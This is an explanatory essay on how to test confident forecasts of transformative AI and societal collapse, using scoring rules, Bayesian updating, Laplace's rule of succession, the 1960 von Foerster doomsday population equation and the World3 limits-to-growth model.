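# How to test confident forecasts of transformative AI and societal collapse

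## What a probabilistic forecast claims and how it can be checked

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or the pace of research at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Societal collapse is a large, fast and lasting loss of population, output or political order. Researchers and writers have been forecasting both for decades. Some give a high probability to an upheaval within a few years or name the year it will come, and one equation from 1960 even gave an exact day. Others are just as sure that nothing of the kind will happen. Governments, companies and individuals have to act before anyone knows who is right, so they need to know how far they can check these forecasts in advance and how much to conclude as the predicted dates pass.

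Forecasts of transformative AI are harder to check than weather forecasts. A meteorologist issues a forecast every day and has a record of thousands within a few years, while someone who forecasts transformative AI may make only a handful in a lifetime, about an event with no precedent. The same tools still apply to both, and most need only arithmetic.

### Dates, medians and hazard rates

A complete forecast of when something will happen is a probability distribution over dates. For every future year, it gives the probability that the event will have happened by then, and it leaves some probability for "never". The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. The tails are the small probabilities at the earliest and latest dates.

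People mostly quote a forecast's median, which leaves out how much probability the forecaster gives to earlier or later dates. In November 2026, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He also gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems make AI research far more efficient without needing more computing power. Someone who heard only his median might think he was relaxed about the next few years.

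The hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet, shows how the two numbers fit together. The middle of Erdil's range is 15% over three years, which leaves an 85% chance that the event does not happen in that time. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is the cube root of 0.85, or about 0.947, so the hazard is about 5.3% a year. If that rate continued, the probability that the event had happened would reach 50% after roughly 13 years, in late 2039. The comparison is rough because full automation and a software-only singularity are different milestones, but it shows that a forecast can consistently combine a distant median with a sizeable chance that the event happens early.

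Hazard rates can vary from year to year, and a forecaster's median date can move later simply because the event hasn't happened yet. Readers often take this for bad faith. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 30% in 2028, 20% in 2029, and 30% later or never. The median falls at the end of 2028. If 2027 passes without the event, the remaining 80% has to be rescaled to 100%, so 2028 gets 30/80, or 37.5%, and 2029 gets 25%. The median is now in 2029, although the forecaster hasn't changed any assumptions. A slipping date is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster. A better test is how much probability the original forecast put on the period that has now passed.

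### Resolution criteria, deadlines and conditions

A forecast can be checked only if people can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Forecasters call the rule for deciding this the resolution criteria. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that people with confident opinions about AI tend to phrase them so that nothing could refute them. They say that AI systems can never reason, but not that an AI system will never beat a human at Go, since a single match could prove that wrong. Enthusiasts do the same when they promise systems "as smart as PhDs" without naming an exam that such a system would pass. Carlini gave his readers about 30 questions whose answers could later be graded. He defined "AI system" in these questions as anything that works without human input, including a language model that can search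 the internet or run programs.

A deadline also helps make a forecast checkable. The forecast "Industrial society will collapse" can never turn out false, because the collapse could always come later. Adding "by 2050, with world population down by a quarter" makes it possible for the forecast to fail. In the meantime, a reader can ask what the forecaster expects to see by 2035.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check. Kokotajlo told Patel that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developers did not intend) within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". If nobody slows down, we can check the forecast against what happens. If governments or companies do slow AI development and no disaster follows, the forecast may never be tested, because it was about what would happen without a slowdown.

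A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is as likely as not. The overall probability is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. If the slowdown happens and the disaster doesn't, the outcome tests the 10% forecast but not the 60% one. A forecaster who wants to be held to account can define a slowdown beforehand, so that a brief pause at one company can't be used as an excuse later. They can also publish the overall probability, which can be tested whether or not a slowdown happens.

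### Calibration and scores

A single outcome cannot prove a 70% forecast wrong, because the forecast allows for both outcomes. But we can check a set of forecasts for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen, so 20 such forecasts should include about 14 that come true.

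A small number of forecasts is weak evidence about calibration, however. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% has about a 7% chance of seeing seven or fewer come true. Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated.

Scoring rules deal with the second problem. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. For example, if five of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who gives every question 50% scores 0.25. Another forecaster gives 90% to five of the questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 10% to the other five, one of which turns out "yes". Eight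 of those forecasts have a squared difference of 0.01 and two have a squared difference of 0.81, so the total is 1.70 and the score is 0.17.

The second forecaster was somewhat overconfident and still did better. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sets out the standard way of separating the two qualities, which splits the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that number. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes among questions given the same forecast. The cautious forecaster scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement. The second forecaster scores 0.01 for calibration, because "90%" meant 80% in practice, and 0.16 for refinement, because they sorted the questions into likely and unlikely ones.

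The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. Again lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. The two rules are fairly close in the middle of the scale and part company near its ends:

| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not |
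|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% worsens it to 0.30. A rule that used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would instead reward exaggerated confidence, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

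Overconfidence sometimes shows before forecasts can be scored. For about half of his questions, Carlini asked readers for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Respondents could give a range as wide as 0 to 100%. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, examined the replies long before the answer was due and found the ranges so narrow and scattered that at least half of them would miss the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

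One question of that sort would not be enough to show overconfidence, since a single surprise can make many careful people wrong at once. But if the respondents' ranges had contained the answer 90% of the time on average, questions on which at most half of them could be right would have made up no more than a fifth of the list (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100% = 90%). Carlini reported overconfidence on all the questions. His respondents were volunteers who read his website, so professional forecasters may not be overconfident to the same degree. He saw overconfidence both among people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and among people who thought language models would never be useful.

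### What a quiet year is worth

A reader who follows two rival forecasters wants to know how far to shift from one to the other as events come in. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds between the two views before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one view divided by its probability under the other. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For any view H and evidence E, the probability of H given E equals the probability of E given H, times the prior probability of H, divided by the overall probability of E. Dividing this expression for one view by the same expression for the other cancels the overall probability of E.

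Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 in 3 chance within a year and another gives it 2%. The year passes and nothing happens. The second forecaster had given that outcome 98% and the first 67%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.67, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the second. A reader who began with even odds between the two views should now put about 60% on the second forecaster's and 40% on the first's. Both forecasts are invented. Paul Christiano did give a one in three chance, recorded in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), but it was for superintelligence, and only if developers do not slow down.

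That is a small shift, and people who mock a failed forecast when the year ends usually make a much larger one. The alarmed forecaster had said that a quiet year was twice as likely as a catastrophe. If this forecaster had put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, mockery would be more justified. The ratio would be 0.98/0.10, or about 10 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds should move to about 91% confidence in the calmer view.

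If the catastrophe does occur, it is much stronger evidence for the forecaster than a quiet year is for the calm view. For the first forecaster, the ratio is 0.333/0.02, or about 17 to 1, which raises the reader's confidence in that forecaster from 50% to 94%. For a forecast of 90%, the ratio would be 45 to 1. It would take a little over seven quiet years, with the first forecaster repeating "1 in 3" every January, to build up 17 to 1 evidence for the calm view.

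If a forecast is about human extinction, nobody would be left to update on it if it came true. The only direct evidence anyone can ever have is years that pass without extinction, and that evidence accumulates slowly. Most of the useful evidence about such forecasts therefore has to come from earlier signs on which the two views also differ, such as whether a technological trend has actually accelerated. Each sign has its own likelihood ratio and enters the calculation in the same way.

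The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule. In the quiet year, the first forecaster's log score is 0.41 and the second's is 0.02. Before rounding, the difference is 0.385, which is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.47. Adding up log scores over several years is therefore equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, provided that each forecast takes account of what came before.

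The example also illustrates a point the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made before OpenAI released GPT-5. He argued that people who gave a low probability to an AI catastrophe should not have been able to predict that the next impressive model would make them more worried, because if they could, they should have been more worried already. Carlsmith admitted to noticing this pattern in himself. A reader who gives the two forecasters even odds of being right avoids it. This reader thinks a catastrophe is 17.7% likely, the average of the two forecasts, and so expects a 17.7% chance that their confidence in the alarmed forecaster will rise to 94% and an 82.3% chance that it will fall to 40%. The weighted average of those two results is 50%, the reader's current confidence, because the fall is smaller than the rise but more likely.

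### Priors for events that have never happened

All this takes the starting probabilities as given. For many events, they can come from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases. Transformative AI has never happened in seventy-odd years of AI research, so its base rate is zero, which cannot be the right probability for next year.

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening each year, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After n years without the event, the probability that it happens in the next year is 1/(n + 2). *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. After 19 years without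 a collapse, the rule gives a 1 in 21 chance that the tower falls down in the next year. That figure is far too high, and the essay notes that the rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events.

Much of the problem comes from the starting assumption. With no observations, the formula gives a probability of 1/2, so using it for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do what people can do) means assuming an even chance that the first year of research would succeed. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, called this implausibly high and noted that it inflates the later estimates.

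The answer also depends on when the counting starts. Davidson mainly used 1956, on the principle that the count should begin when serious research began. From 1956 to 2026 is 70 years, which gives a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4%, for the next year. Someone could argue that the relevant effort began with the rise of deep learning around 2012. The count is then 14 years, and the chance is 1 in 16, or just over 6%. Over the next ten years, the two starting dates give 12% and 40%. The formula is the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because of a judgement about history on which reasonable people disagree.

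Davidson made the hidden assumptions explicit with a method he called semi-informative priors, which still assumes a sequence of trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the method's output as the probability of AGI next year given no AGI yet, which is a hazard rate. The user chooses the start date, the chance of success on the first trial, how quickly failures lower that chance, and what counts as a trial, which could be a calendar year or a doubling of the computing power that goes into AI systems. If, purely for illustration, the first-trial chance is 1 in 100 instead of Laplace's 1/2 and the speed of updating is unchanged, the probability after n failures is 1/(n + 100). The probability for the next year is then 0.6% with a 1956 start and 0.9% with a 2012 start. The start date now makes little difference, but only because the result depends mostly on the 1 in 100,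 which has to be defended.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of the Epoch AI piece, objected that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. That seems too harsh, since the method at least shows where people disagree, but the objection to the first trial is hard to answer. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* describes another defect in Laplace's original rule, time-inconsistency, which means that the forecast depends on the unit of time. After one uneventful year, counting in years gives a 33% chance of the event in the next year, while counting in months gives 48%. After 70 years the choice of unit hardly matters. Epoch AI warns that the rule does especially badly when the record is short and there is already reason to expect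 a long wait.

A long record without an event is a reason to give it a low annual probability, and anyone who gives a high one should explain what has changed. But the record does not justify a probability of zero, however long it gets.

### The trouble with zero

In November 2026 Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who co-hosts a programme on AI news, appeared on the podcast *Doom Debates*. Its host, Liron Shapira, gives Narayanan's probability of AI doom by 2050 as "literally zero". Narayanan thought AI systems might begin to improve themselves within a year, and he said it was possible that all biological creatures would die. Yet he agreed that the death of all humans was completely ruled out. He argued that no single AI system can take control of the future, because many competing parties keep each other in check and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

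Those may be good reasons for a low probability, but they cannot justify a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero times any finite ratio is still zero. By contrast, someone who starts at one in a million and then sees two independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times more probable if doom is coming than if it isn't, ends up at about even odds. The log score also gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

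A probability based on an argument also has to allow for the argument being wrong. Suppose Narayanan were 99% sure that competition and cost rule out doom, and gave doom a 5% chance if that argument is wrong. His overall probability of doom would be 1% × 5%, or 1 in 2,000, and evidence could still change it.

He may not have meant exactly zero. When Shapira first asked him for a figure, he said that it was probably 0%, with "maybe 5% on the high end", and anyone who considers 5% a possible answer does not hold a probability of zero. He also gave a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon substrate, which many people would count as doom but he evidently does not. So the dispute is partly about resolution criteria, and if the two men had agreed on a definition of doom in advance, they would probably have had a number they could both use.

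The same arithmetic applies to certainty that something will happen. A forecaster who gives an event a 100% probability gives zero probability to it not happening, and one who names a single date, with no range around it, gives zero probability to every other date.

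## The 1960 equation that put infinite population on 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it reaches infinity in late 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois. The journal Science published the paper under a title that named the day as Friday, 13 November. The day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The year came from the fit, and they gave it an error of 5.5 years either way, so the forecast was less precise than the title suggests.

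### A growth rate that rises with size

If the average number of surviving offspring per member stays the same, a population grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage a year. Biologists usually assume that the percentage falls as the population gets denser, because its members compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The population then levels off in an S-shaped curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle.

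Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for creatures that can communicate. People form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole species acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then survive better, and its growth rate would rise with its size. Von Foerster and colleagues offered little evidence beyond the growth of cities and mass communication, and treated the idea as a hypothesis to test on the data.

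The infinity follows from that assumption in a few lines. Call the population N and let its growth rate be a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated. Then

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Collecting the terms in N on one side and integrating gives

kN^(−1/k) = a₀(T − t)

where T is the constant of integration. Solving for N gives

N = C/(T − t)^k, with C = (k/a₀)^k

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is k/(T − t), and when k is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before T. In 1960, with 66 years left, the next doubling would take 33 years and the one after that about 17, and infinitely many doublings would occur before T.

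For the data, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates from encyclopaedias, almanacs and other reference works, covering the time of Christ to 1958, after dropping any that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave them these constants:

- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- C = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The authors added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

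### The formula against the count

The table compares the formula with the UN's estimates for the middle of each year, as reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The formula's growth rate is 0.99/(T − t).

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Estimate relative to formula | Growth rate in formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% above | 1.5% | 1.6% |
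| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1993 | 5.56 | 5.59 | 1% above | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 12% below | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 38% below | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 72% below | 15.5% | 0.9% |

The formula's population figure for 1993 was almost exactly right, but only because the predicted and actual curves were crossing. The actual growth rate was by then half the formula's, which someone who checked only that one figure would have missed.

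The fit's typical error of 7% is a rough measure of noise. The population count was 14% below the formula in 2001 and 21% below in 2004, three times the typical error, and the gap was widening every year. A defender could still have moved the date to 2032, the late end of its stated range. With the other constants unchanged, that makes the formula match the count in 2003, but the gap is 14% again by 2009 and 22% by 2012, after which no reasonable allowance for error can reconcile the two.

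On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.33 billion people, if we interpolate between the UN's projections for July 2026 and January 2027. The population was growing by about 0.8% a year. Researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*.

### The earlier sign in the growth rate

Anyone watching the growth rate could have abandoned the formula long before the population count disproved it. FRED's *Population Growth for World*, which carries the World Bank's series, shows growth between 2.0% and 2.1% a year from 1963 to 1971. Growth then fell seven years in a row, to 1.75% in 1978, while the formula's rate rose from 1.8% to 2.0%. The actual rate dropped below the formula's in about 1974, nearly twenty years before the actual population dropped below the formula's figure.

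The count lagged because it is the sum of all earlier growth. In the 1960s the population had grown faster than the formula predicted, and it took two decades for that lead to disappear. In 1987 Science published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a note by Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University (listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*). The title was correct, since the count was 7% above the formula that year, but the lead was already shrinking because the population was growing at 1.8% and the formula required 2.5%.

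Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how strongly those seven falls count against the formula. Suppose the measured rate falls in 30% of years if the formula is right, because of random variation, and in 70% of years if growth is levelling off. Each fall then has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 against the formula. Seven independent falls would make the ratio about 377 to 1, but they are not independent, because birth rates change slowly and one fall makes another likely under either view. If the seven provide only as much evidence as three independent falls, the ratio is about 13 to 1, and a reader who began at even odds should be 93% confident that the formula has failed.

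The percentages are invented. People in 1978 had rougher figures than we have now, and got them later, so it would have been reasonable to wait a few more years before judging the formula. But growth stayed between 1.7% and 1.8% through the 1980s, while the rate the formula predicted climbed from 2.1% to 2.7%. By 1990 there was little doubt that growth had stopped following the formula, even though the population was still 4% above the formula's figure.

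The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, says the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. That may be true, but with the published constants its population figure for 1980 was about 10% too low, and its growth rate was diverging from the actual rate in those decades.

### Why the long fit was weak evidence

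The formula's agreement with two thousand years of population estimates is a weaker test than the time span suggests, because according to the formula, the population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958. The fit used 24 estimates, but they all describe one slowly rising curve, so neighbouring points carry much the same information. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that they needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in years, but reaching an infinite population would take infinitely many more doublings.

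The early estimates were also poor. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 0. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fits a related curve to modern reconstructions, which gives about 190 million for that year. Nobody counted the world's population then, so the modern figure is uncertain too, but the difference is far larger than the 7% by which the 1960 data differed from the formula.

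Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found that a hyperbola like the 1960 one fits the population data only from about 1700 to 2000. Before then the population grew much more slowly, though still faster than exponentially from about 3000 BC. His curve for the period before 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. This undercuts the claim about Charlemagne, who would have predicted a date about eleven centuries after 2026 if he had used that curve. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700, which no earlier data could have revealed, to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

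The date was less certain than the stated error implied, because that error assumes that the equation has the right form and that the estimates are independent. Yakovenko describes a later study in which Johansen and Sornette fitted data up to 2000 with population becoming infinite in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and found workable exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the constants, suggests that even 2100 fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

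The formula's more serious weakness was its mechanism. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, thinks it may have captured a real feedback in which more people produce more knowledge, and better technology then keeps more people alive. But in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, he explains that population growth accelerated in recent centuries mainly because mortality fell, especially among children. Once few children die, further reductions in child mortality add little growth, and the number of births per woman has a biological limit.

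A reader in 1960 could have worked out roughly when the formula would exceed that limit. Even countries with very large families seldom grow by more than about 4% a year from births alone, and the formula's growth rate passes 4% in 2002. By mid-2025, the formula predicts that the population will double in less than nine months. So it had to fail at least two decades before its 2026 date, even if people had kept wanting large families.

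The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Knowledge and technology continued to grow, but people no longer used the gains to have more children. The formula has no separate term for fertility, so it could not represent this change.

Yakovenko's own forecast runs into the same problem. He replaced T − t in the hyperbola with a quantity that never reaches zero, so the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of going to infinity. It fits the data up to 2023 well. But the World Bank's figure for 2025, in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, is 8.215 billion, only about ten weeks' growth below that peak. The population was still growing by 0.9% a year, about twice the rate on his curve. The UN expects the peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion.

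### Satire, warning and press

The 1960 paper's subtitle says the forecast holds only if the population keeps growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. The paper also playfully runs the equation backwards to date a lone "Adam" and puts him 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. This result was a fairly plain hint that the formula works only over a limited range.

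Von Foerster and colleagues also had a serious purpose. At the time, optimists about population growth trusted technology to feed everyone, and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, then took the argument to an absurd conclusion in which our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a population control that would work like a thermostat. It would have to roughly halve the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family.

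Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) introduced von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". The article later said that he did not really believe in an infinite population and was trying to draw attention to birth control. It ended by noting that he had three children. The comic strip Pogo also took up the story, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that some commentators read the paper as a parody of the population scare.

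The paper's conditional forecast was never tested, because people stopped reproducing as they had before. Its description of how population grows was wrong. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to the cut the paper's authors wanted, but there is little reason to credit one paper with the decline. Ediev notes that people almost everywhere now say they want about two children, so in his view humanity already had a built-in peoplo-stat.

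### The same curve for economic output

The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the equation in *1960* (Alexander, 2019). He argued that technology had grown with population because people invent things, and that this feedback loop broke when population growth slowed in the 1960s. AI might restore the loop by letting a richer world turn money into researchers without first raising more children. Alexander called the essay very speculative and, in the version read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), credited most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano.

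The mathematics carries over if we replace population with economic output, Y:

dY/dt = aY^(1 + ε)

Suppose a fixed share of output pays for AI researchers and the growth rate is proportional to their number. Then ε is 1 and output follows the 1960 hyperbola. If extra researchers help less than proportionally, ε lies between 0 and 1, and output in the formula still reaches infinity, but later. If ε is 0, growth is exponential. If new ideas become harder to find faster than research expands, ε is negative and growth slows. The argument for an economic explosion therefore requires ε to stay above 0, which AI researchers alone do not guarantee.

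In 2020 the economist David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this family to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention moves the economy itself and all later growth starts from the new level. The 1960 fit treats gaps between the estimates and the curve as errors that don't affect later growth. Simulating many futures with Roodman's model gave a distribution of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests, and did not expect output to become infinite.

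Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in an essay the same year that estimates of output before about 1500 are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. There could equally have been a few long periods of fairly steady growth, separated by upheavals such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If so, a new acceleration would need a new cause, and the old curve could not be used to predict its date.

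Yakovenko's results partly support both Garfinkel and Roodman. The sharp change around 1700 looks like one of Garfinkel's upheavals, while the faster-than-exponential growth over the preceding millennia fits Roodman's model. Output data can do little to settle the disagreement, because estimates for the distant past are mostly a guessed population multiplied by a guessed income close to subsistence, which adds the uncertainty about income to the uncertainty about population.

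Garfinkel's objection seems strong enough that the 2047 date should carry little weight. Alexander's argument about AI could still be right even if ancient growth was not hyperbolic, but the evidence for it has to come from how AI affects research now. The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, cautions that current rates of progress in AI may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. The same caution applies to forecasts that fit superexponential curves to the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

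The growth rate again offers an early check. On a smooth hyperbola with k = 1 that reaches infinity in the middle of 2047, world output grows by 5% a year in 2027, 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2042. It has recently grown by about 3% a year. Roodman's model allows for shocks, so we could learn little from one slow year, but a decade of growth near 3% would be strong evidence against an explosion around 2047.

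## Two models of resource collapse, World3 and the deforestation model

World3 is a computer model of the world economy and its environment. Unlike the 1960 population equation, it has separate terms for food, fuel and family size. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with long-term global problems, and described the results in the 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*. In the best-known run, industry and population grow into the 21st century and then shrink fast. In 2020 two researchers used a much smaller model, of people and forests, and estimated that civilisation had less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse.

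### How growth turns into collapse in World3

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a whole, without separating countries or rich and poor. Its five linked parts are population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who have their own 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more of the machines needed to build factories.

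Growth in World3 ends when another part of the model limits it. In the best-known run, that limit is the supply of non-renewable resources, which World3 treats as a single stock. According to *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the stock is gone. The share then climbs steeply because the remaining resources are poorer and harder to reach, and it reaches 60% when a quarter of the stock is left. If resource use grows by 4% a year, the stock falls from a half to a quarter in about ten years, and the share of industrial capital available for everything else falls from 95% to 40%.

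Industry can then no longer replace worn-out machines while also supplying farms, schools and hospitals. Output falls, food runs short, death rates rise and the population declines. Delays make the fall steeper. Pollution may take decades to damage health or harvests, and children already born will grow up and have families whatever happens to resources. Population and industry therefore overshoot, growing past the level the environment can support before the damage slows them.

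### Scenarios and their dates

The 1972 book contained 12 scenarios. Each shows what happens in the model under one set of assumptions, and none has a probability attached. The "standard run", also called "business as usual", keeps the model's relationships as they were between 1900 and 1970. According to *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), welfare in this scenario stops rising in about 2020 and the collapse starts in about 2030. In the team's 2004 version of the model, population also peaks in about 2030.

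The team wrote that its graphs were "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only". Many critics ignored this and claimed that the book had predicted a collapse by 2000. In every scenario, the world economy is still growing in 2000, but Turner found the claim in journals, textbooks and a United Nations report. The team's one real forecast was that growth would end before 2100 unless society changed course. That forecast has a condition and a deadline, so it can be shown to be wrong, but probably not for decades.

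If World3's scenarios are not forecasts, their agreement with later data does not count as successful forecasting either. Supporters sometimes overlook this. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Branderhorst wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately over several decades.

### What the data up to 2000 could test

Turner, who worked at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. This was a fair test because the team had set up the model with data up to 1970. The first scenario was the standard run. In the second, "comprehensive technology", recycling, pollution control and better harvests delay the collapse until late this century. In the third, "stabilised world", people also choose small families and limit industrial growth, and no collapse occurs.

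The table shows how far each scenario was above or below the data in 2000. A range means that Turner measured the variable in more than one way.

| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
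| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run matched the data best. Turner allowed for differences of up to 20%, given the uncertainty in the data and the model, and only the death rate was clearly outside that range. The population figure was right partly by luck, because births and deaths were both too high and the errors cancelled out.

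But the two scenarios that fit poorly assumed reforms that nobody carried out. Under comprehensive technology, for example, industry recycles 75% of its materials, pollution falls to a quarter of its 1970 rate and yields from farmland double. The poor fit shows that the world did not make such changes, but not that it will collapse without them, because Turner had no scenario in which people carry on as before and growth slows gently.

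The mechanism that causes the collapse had also barely begun to operate by 2000. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of the original energy resources were still in the ground, so extraction needed little extra capital. Even on the lower estimate, he expected a noticeable rise in the capital needed only in about 2030. He argued that a serious flaw in one part of the model would spread through the feedbacks and worsen the fit elsewhere. That is reasonable for the relationships that mattered between 1970 and 2000, but his data would not have revealed an error in the extraction rule that applies only once more than half the resources are gone. Turner called the evidence for overshoot and collapse "considerable but not complete".

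### Four scenarios that had barely diverged

Branderhorst repeated the comparison for her master's thesis at Harvard and later published it under the name Gaya Herrington as *Update to limits to growth* (2021). She used the 2004 version of World3, ten variables and data that mostly ended between 2016 and 2018. She added "business as usual 2", which starts with twice the resources, to Turner's three scenarios. In this scenario, industry grows for about 20 years longer before pollution causes the collapse. In the 2004 version, the comprehensive technology scenario leads to a moderate decline because the new technology becomes expensive.

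Branderhorst counted how often each scenario was the closest match to a variable, including every scenario in a tie. Comprehensive technology scored seven, business as usual 2 scored six, business as usual scored four, and stabilised world scored three. For two variables, no scenario was close enough to count. Business as usual 2 ends in collapse and comprehensive technology in a mild decline, but Branderhorst concluded that the data were not enough to distinguish them because the two scenarios diverge only after 2020.

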